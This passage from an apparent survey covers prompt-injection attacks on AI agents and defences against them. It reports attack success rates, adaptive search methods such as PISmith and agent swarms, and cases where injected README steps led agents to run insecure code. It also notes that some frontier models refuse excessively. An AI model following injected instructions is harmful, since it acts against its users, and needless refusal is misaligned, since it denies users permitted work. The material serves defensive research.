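On SEP, Chen and colleagues counted an injection as successful only when three judge models, asked three times each, all agreed that the answer followed it. This strict rule could miss successes, but a manual check of 1,024 answers found no mistakes. SEP's official test, which checks for a telltale word, wrongly counted 67 of the same answers as successes.

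The trained model also resisted instructions written on images, although all its training attacks were text. An adaptive attack with 1,600 attempts never succeeded for any of three goals, whereas it succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The model probably learned something general about not following instructions found in data, since this resistance would be surprising if it had only memorised the wording of its training attacks.

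### The attacks that still work

DTaP, a larger collection of agent tasks, contains 1,838 fixed attacks that the team could run. These succeeded 50.8% of the time against the undefended Qwen model, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. In 481 of the attacks, the injected task was close in meaning to the user's own, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis when the user wanted a diagnosis. These succeeded against SecPO 12.3% of the time, about twice the rate for the rest.

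Chen and colleagues examined all 140 successful attacks on DTaP and the seven on AgentDojo. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user wanted a programming environment repaired, and the project's README file listed unrelated, insecure code as a requirement. The agent repaired the environment but also wrote and ran the insecure code. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

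Under the narrow definition, following the README was an error because the file was untrusted. But a programmer might want an agent to follow some steps in a README, and would then have to say which ones. Some of the remaining failures are therefore close to cases where training can't help unless the agent has more information about what the user authorised.

The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo also rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the median from $2.56 to $13.20. The increase may deter attackers who want to hijack ordinary inboxes, but not those targeting a company's payroll.

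### The effect on ordinary work

Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen model's utility on nine benchmarks. The last one measures how often the agent completes the user's task under attack.

| Benchmark | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 84.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
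| Minerva Math, harder mathematics | 96.1% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| AlpacaEval2, general instructions | 80.6% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| SEP, instructions with data | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo, office tasks | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, tasks that depend on what the agent finds | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DTaP, agent tasks under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

SecPO lowered four scores, none by more than 0.9 points. The choice of training loss also seems to affect utility. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.7% on AlpacaEval2. Training on searched attacks lowered the score to 19.4% with DPO but left it at 23.7% with SecPO.

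The main risk here is that a trained model will ignore data it needs. The science and mathematics scores barely test for this, because those questions come without any untrusted documents and a model that ignored all data could still answer them. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are more informative because the agent has to use what it reads. In one AgentDyn task, the user wants new running shoes if the pair they bought that day has a rating below 4.0. The trained agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. But AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so it could easily miss a loss of a few points.

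These benchmarks largely omit some kinds of legitimate work, including translation. Chen and colleagues' training data don't target translation, and Hermon and colleagues found secure models leaving out legitimate text in translation and other tasks. Standard scores also didn't reveal that SecAlign would send more unwanted replies to the paired emails than the model it started from.

Frontier models from the large companies may also refuse too often. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, slightly fewer than the undefended Qwen model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues inspected Opus 5.0's answers and found that excessive refusals explained much of the shortfall.

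### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Adversarial training works only as well as the attacks it uses, and collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

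The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most effective attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the other. The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording, and the checks meant to ensure variety measure only the wording.

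The test used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already beaten the undefended model on them. The difference was 19 successes against 11, and chance could explain some of it, although the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for using a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. When not under attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after training, compared with 61.86% before. The difference is three tasks if the test used all 97 of AgentDojo's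 ordinary tasks.

OpenAI also found that variety matters, on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against several defending models at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the main reinforcement learning of a GPT-5 model. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. The training rewarded the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing the user's task, so refusing everything was a poor strategy.

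The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender, but targeted each defender's particular weaknesses when it faced several. When an attacker was trained against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one model did not always work on the others.

OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left whole areas, including coding agents, out of the injection training. Robustness rose above 50% on these held-out tests and reached 89% on the best one. The training generalised, though a substantial share of the hardest attacks still worked. Grading errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

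### Model size and reasoning time

There is limited evidence on how model size affects resistance to injection. The most effective of the three SEP attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13.3% against the trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families and the attacks used in training had targeted only Llama. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues' Qwen model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, which has additional defences and which they estimate to be at least 100 times larger. Suitable training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, at least for a moderately sized model.

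Reasoning before answering didn't protect the undefended Qwen model. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 26.7% of the time with reasoning on and 26.9% with it off. On DTaP, the rates were 52.4% and 50.8%. Chen and colleagues trained and tested SecPO only with reasoning off.

*SecOPD*, a training method for reasoning models, still let 48.4% of the DTaP attacks succeed with its original training data. When Chen and colleagues replaced the simulated injections in that data with injections from their search, the rate fell to 15.5%. Under genetic search on SEP, with reasoning off, the same replacement reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%. How well the method worked therefore depended heavily on the quality of the attacks it trained on, and its tenfold improvement against another kind of attacker did not extend to these attacks.

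Reasoning may be more useful if the model applies it to a specific question. Like PIPETTE, the defence in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) checks whether each tool call follows from the user's task. The paper argues that an attacker can rewrite the text that a detector inspects but cannot rewrite the task, which is a good reason to check actions instead of wording. The check can fail if the attacker convincingly presents an action as part of the task, as in many of the attacks that still succeed against SecPO.

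### How the results compare with the proofs

The oracle identity shows that the narrow version of the problem has a correct target for each training example, which is the undefended model's response to the clean data. That response is both secure and useful, so no theorem can show that security and utility conflict on those examples. The identity doesn't prove that a network can match the oracle on every possible input, or that a correct target exists when a genuine request and a forgery look the same.

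The stable utility scores are also evidence against a large unavoidable trade-off, at least for these tasks. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues implies a trade-off only when the reliable feature is sometimes wrong, and here the software always labelled the untrusted data correctly. The nine benchmarks don't rule out a small loss of utility, or a larger one in work such as translation. In IH-Challenge, the amount of needless refusal depended strongly on whether the training data penalised it, so the choice of data caused much of it.

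Some attacks still succeed, as one would expect when training covers only some of the possible attacks. Montasser and colleagues' guarantee assumes that training accounts for the worst message in every example, whereas SecPO uses the best of 240 attempts from one search program. Bubeck and colleagues' counting argument implies that 19,157 examples would be enough to learn a 1,000-bit rule with an error rate of about 4% under attack, if training found the worst message each time and could search all the rules. SecPO's worst rate on SEP was 13.3%, in a test whose tasks and attack program both differed from those in training.

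These results don't show whether the attack success rate has a floor. Against the Qwen model, genetic search's success rate fell from 93.7% to 60.9% with better training attacks and then to 13.3% with a better loss. Any floor in this test is therefore no higher than about 13%, but it could be 10%, 1% or zero. To find evidence of a floor, researchers would have to keep adding varied attacks and computing power until further training stopped helping. OpenAI's models were still becoming more robust with each release up to GPT-5.6. Against that model, GPT-Red's average success rate was below 4% in a simulation of a public attack competition.

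## What adaptive attacks can and cannot show

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. One particular attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and a better attacker might succeed more often. Every measured rate is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is, and that bound can be far too low if the search for attacks was weak.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

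A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed. If the developer trains on those or similar attacks, a low success rate may show only that the model recognises them. An attacker who can query the finished defence can try different attacks.

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences for image classifiers with new attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to existing attacks, which hid the model's errors without removing them. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences, most of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training held up better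 than the rest, at least against changes of the size used in training.

Defences against injection show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* averaged the highest attack success rate against each of several defences for the small model Qwen3-4B. The average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

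Some of this gap may come from more attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gave an attacker ten attempts at each forbidden request, and success rose by 8 to 40 points compared with a fixed test. On one of the two models, most of the increase remained even when the attacker never saw the model's responses. These attacks were jailbreaks, but extra attempts could also explain part of the gap in any injection test that compares one fixed attempt with many adaptive ones.

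### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the lesson from image classifiers to language models. They attacked twelve published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some attacks, run the defended model on them, score the results and use the scores to choose the next proposals. They used four kinds of search:

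- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores.
- Genetic search keeps the best candidates and has a language model rewrite them.
- Human attackers revise their own attempts. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The team considered attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see only the probabilities of its outputs, and attackers who see only the text it produces. They gave every attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack exists, not how much computation it needs. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

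The table gives results for nine of the ten injection defences. The tenth was evaluated with a different measure, but the attack bypassed it in every trial.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on simple injections | 100% |
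| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on preferences | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

In Meta-SecAlign's own report, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Genetic search raised the attack success rate to 96% on the same benchmark. The test sets and attacks differ between defences, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

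On selected scenarios and defences, genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A working injection therefore existed in each of the 31% of cases where the search found none. The result doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search, because it compares one program with a whole group of people.

Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences in their study to early image defences that trained on weak or precomputed attacks. Their results are strong evidence against that kind of training. They provide much less evidence about training on attacks found by searching against the current model, which Nasr and colleagues single out as the approach that worked for images.

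### One defence, seven attackers

*PISmith* (2026) shows how much a measured attack success rate (ASR) can depend on the attack program. Yin, Geng and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign with several programs and averaged the results over 13 sets of tasks. ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
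|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 7% | – |
| Tree search | 11% | – |
| PAIR | 16% | – |
| Strategy-based search | 21% | – |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

A developer who tested this model with standard reinforcement learning would have concluded that it resisted 95% of injections. It resisted only 13% of injections from PISmith, which also uses reinforcement learning, with the same attacking model and the same 100 training exercises.

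The difference comes from how the attacking model learns when it rarely succeeds. It receives a reward of 1 if an injection works and 0 otherwise. Against a strong defence almost every reward is 0, so the attacking model copies its few early successes, its output becomes repetitive and it stops finding anything new. PISmith adds a bonus for varied output whenever variety falls too low, and makes this bonus larger when successes are rare. It also gives rare successes up to five times their normal weight in training. ASR@1 was 57% with only the bonus and 9% with only the extra weight.

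Yin and colleagues also measured the utility of seven other defences on Qwen3-4B. The ones that preserved utility were easy to break, and the more resistant ones also blocked legitimate content. Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences can't combine high utility with a low attack success rate. However, all seven are wrappers (added instructions, detectors or data filters), so the result doesn't establish that training has the same trade-off.

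Later trained models appear to combine utility with resistance to adaptive attacks. In their own tests, SecPO and PIPETTE kept utility roughly level while limiting the best adaptive attacks to success rates of about 13% and 10%, respectively. Neither result comes from the 13 sets of tasks PISmith used, so these results can't be compared exactly with PISmith's.

A better-trained attacker could still raise those figures, as happened with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. After training on one group of AgentDojo tasks, PISmith had an ASR@1 of 24% and an ASR@10 of 38% on the whole benchmark. Adding coding-site tasks from AgentDyn to PISmith's training raised these to 52% and 75% against the same model.

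### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

An email assistant that resists 99.9% of injections would therefore probably fail at least once against a stranger who sent 800 independent ones.

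Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the risk when some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an injection always works on one inbox in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate is 10%, and the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts, but the true figure stays at 10% however often the attacker repeats it. More generally, if the success rate P varies between situations and attempts within each situation are independent, then

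$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-P)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)^k .$$

In Anthropic's published figures, the success rate rises much more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. According to VentureBeat, the company's system card of February 2026 gives a success rate without safeguards of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 95% after 15. The standard reinforcement learning attack on Meta-SecAlign likewise went from 5% to 13% over ten attempts, while independent attempts would have reached 40%.

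But the formula underestimates an attacker who learns from failures. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacking model a fixed number of queries and had it either make separate attempts or repeatedly revise one attack. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

A success rate without a stated k is therefore hard to interpret, and the definition of an attempt also matters. PISmith's ASR@1 counts one injection, but the attacking model has already queried the defence many times during training. The stranger in the email example might get only one chance and never see how the assistant responds, but they could still rehearse on a copy of the assistant. OpenAI's attacking model GPT-Red refined its attack in a simulation before using it on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including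 cancelling another customer's order. A limit on the number of emails from one sender would not stop such an attacker.

For an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is, the average success rate is more useful than ASR@k. If 0.1% of injections work, emailing one to each of a million assistants will produce a thousand successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

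OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are averages per query, so they don't measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the corresponding failure rates for the GPT-5.6 family as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

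*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card for the newer GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's text describes "substantial improvements" over the previous generation but doesn't state that number, and it shows the indirect result only in a chart. If 97.13% is right, GPT-6 Sol fails on about 2.9% of queries, a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but far worse than Astra's 0.21%.

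OpenAI's card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from these competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero even at 100 attempts, in a test with 19 scenarios. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, it reports a rate of about 18% for one attempt.

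Google's best results also come from attacks written for other models. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. The paper then tests the same family of models with a much stronger adaptive attack.

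In this attack, 16 AI agents work in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 injections, and the agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. The target is an agent that has almost finished a task for its user, such as booking a tutoring session. The injection has to make it call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details, for instance to record health measurements. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions to test whether a model follows instructions in data when it can't rely on recognizing a dangerous request.

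Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of the seven models tested. When another copy of Argon controlled the attacking agents, it resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios up to the 150th query, but in only 66 by the end of the search. Three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, each resisted in one scenario.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Outside safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
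| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Anthropic's tests | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Anthropic's tests | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude, February 2026 | Anthropic's tests | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's agent benchmark | 1 | Not stated | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepMind's agent swarm | 150 | Off | 13% |
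| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepMind's agent swarm | Up to 320 | Off | 34% |

The differences between rows don't show which company's model is safest. Argon's 34% comes from a search designed to break it, with the safeguards outside the model turned off and mostly harmless attack goals, while Astra's 8.5% comes from attacks that people had already written. Nobody has published a result for Astra against DeepMind's swarm. The February figures for Claude are for a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

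In Argon's failures, the user never asked for anything like the injected action. The pairwise theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and better training could in principle remove them all.

### What follows from a success or a failure

A defence is robust to a set of attacks if every attack in the set fails, so one successful attack shows that it isn't robust. The claim that no defence can be robust is much stronger, because it is true only if every possible defence can be beaten by at least one attack. Breaking twelve defences confirms this only for those twelve. It is a reason to distrust similar defences, but it can't rule out a robust defence that works differently.

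A failed search is even weaker evidence. Kurakin and colleagues first attacked Argon with three smaller Gemini models, each leading its own swarm with the same budget. Argon resisted each of them in all 100 scenarios, so a developer with only those three attackers would have seen no successful attacks. When Argon itself was the attacker, it found successful injections in 13 of the scenarios within 150 queries. The researchers found that Argon was better at making the injected action look like a step the user's task required.

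*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training defence, tested its model against the adaptive attack PISmith, but the attack never succeeded often enough to learn anything. The paper does not count this as a result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claims robustness only to fixed attacks.

A failed search for attacks does rule out those that the search would have found. How much it rules out depends on how good the search was, which testers can check by running it on a model with known weaknesses. GPT-Red passed such a check in Wallace and colleagues' reconstruction of a public competition, where it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Its failures against a later model are therefore more informative than those of a program that rarely succeeds against any model, though people may still find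 kinds of attack that it never tries.

OpenAI's tests of "dots", agents that run continuously and handle a user's mail, show how much a run of failures can establish. In one test, 100 simulated agents received 16,600 hostile emails among many ordinary ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. If the emails were independent draws from one source of attacks, the true success rate for that source would probably be below 3/16,600, or about 0.02%. (With n failures and no successes, 3/n is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.)

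In a second test, GPT-Red revised its emails in response to the agent's behaviour. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 searches and never succeeded. The relevant success rate is per search, and 100 failed searches are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Both estimates apply only to this attacker. Human testers found some attacks on the same agents. OpenAI changed the rules for when an agent must ask its user for confirmation, which stopped the attacks in the scenarios it retested. The company says that some known weaknesses remain, but that they are hard to reproduce and usually depend on elaborate preparation.

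### Certificates for text

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated set can change a system's answer to a given input. It doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks. Researchers have developed certificates for images and text, but most cover only attacks that make a limited number of changes.

Randomised smoothing, which began with images, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. For text, the alteration can be deletion. Suppose a system keeps each token of the inbox with probability q, deletes the rest, and asks the model for a yes-or-no decision. An attacker inserts r tokens. With probability (1 − q)ʳ, the system deletes all of them, and what remains is distributed exactly as it would have been without the attack. If a share P of the copies of the clean inbox lead to the right decision, the share after the attack is therefore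 at least

$$(1-q)^r\,P.$$

As long as this is more than one half, the majority decision stays right, whatever the inserted tokens are. (In practice the system estimates P from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.)

If q is 5% and the model always decides correctly on the clean copies, the guarantee covers up to 13 inserted tokens. A stranger's email might contain 300. To cover that many, the system could keep only about one token in 430, or about 12 tokens of a 5,000-token inbox. A model that sees 12 random tokens will probably never send the tax documents, so the certificate could cover that decision, but the model couldn't summarise the inbox.

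Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a filter against jailbreaks. The filter checks the prompt and also versions of it with some tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if it flags any version. Suppose the filter recognises a certain harmful request, and an attacker tries to disguise it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it within 21 checks. If the added tokens can be anywhere, many more checks are needed. Removing up to five tokens from a prompt of 100 gives about 79 million versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt.

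Applied to injection, this certificate would cover messages that consist of an instruction the filter already recognises plus a few extra tokens. An attacker who can write the whole message can instead phrase the instruction so that the filter doesn't recognise it in any of the shortened versions.

As with the geometric theorems, the difficulty is the limit on edits. A limit on the number of hostile documents fits injection better. In 2024 Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed certificates based on such a limit for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages. The model answers from each page separately and the system combines the answers, so a hostile page of any length can affect only one of the separate answers.

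This works well when several pages contain the same answer, but ten emails usually say different things. An assistant could still summarise each email in a separate run and put the summaries together. No message from the stranger could then affect the other nine summaries. But the assistant could no longer connect one email with another, such as by noticing that a later message cancels a meeting, and the stranger could still control the summary of their own email.
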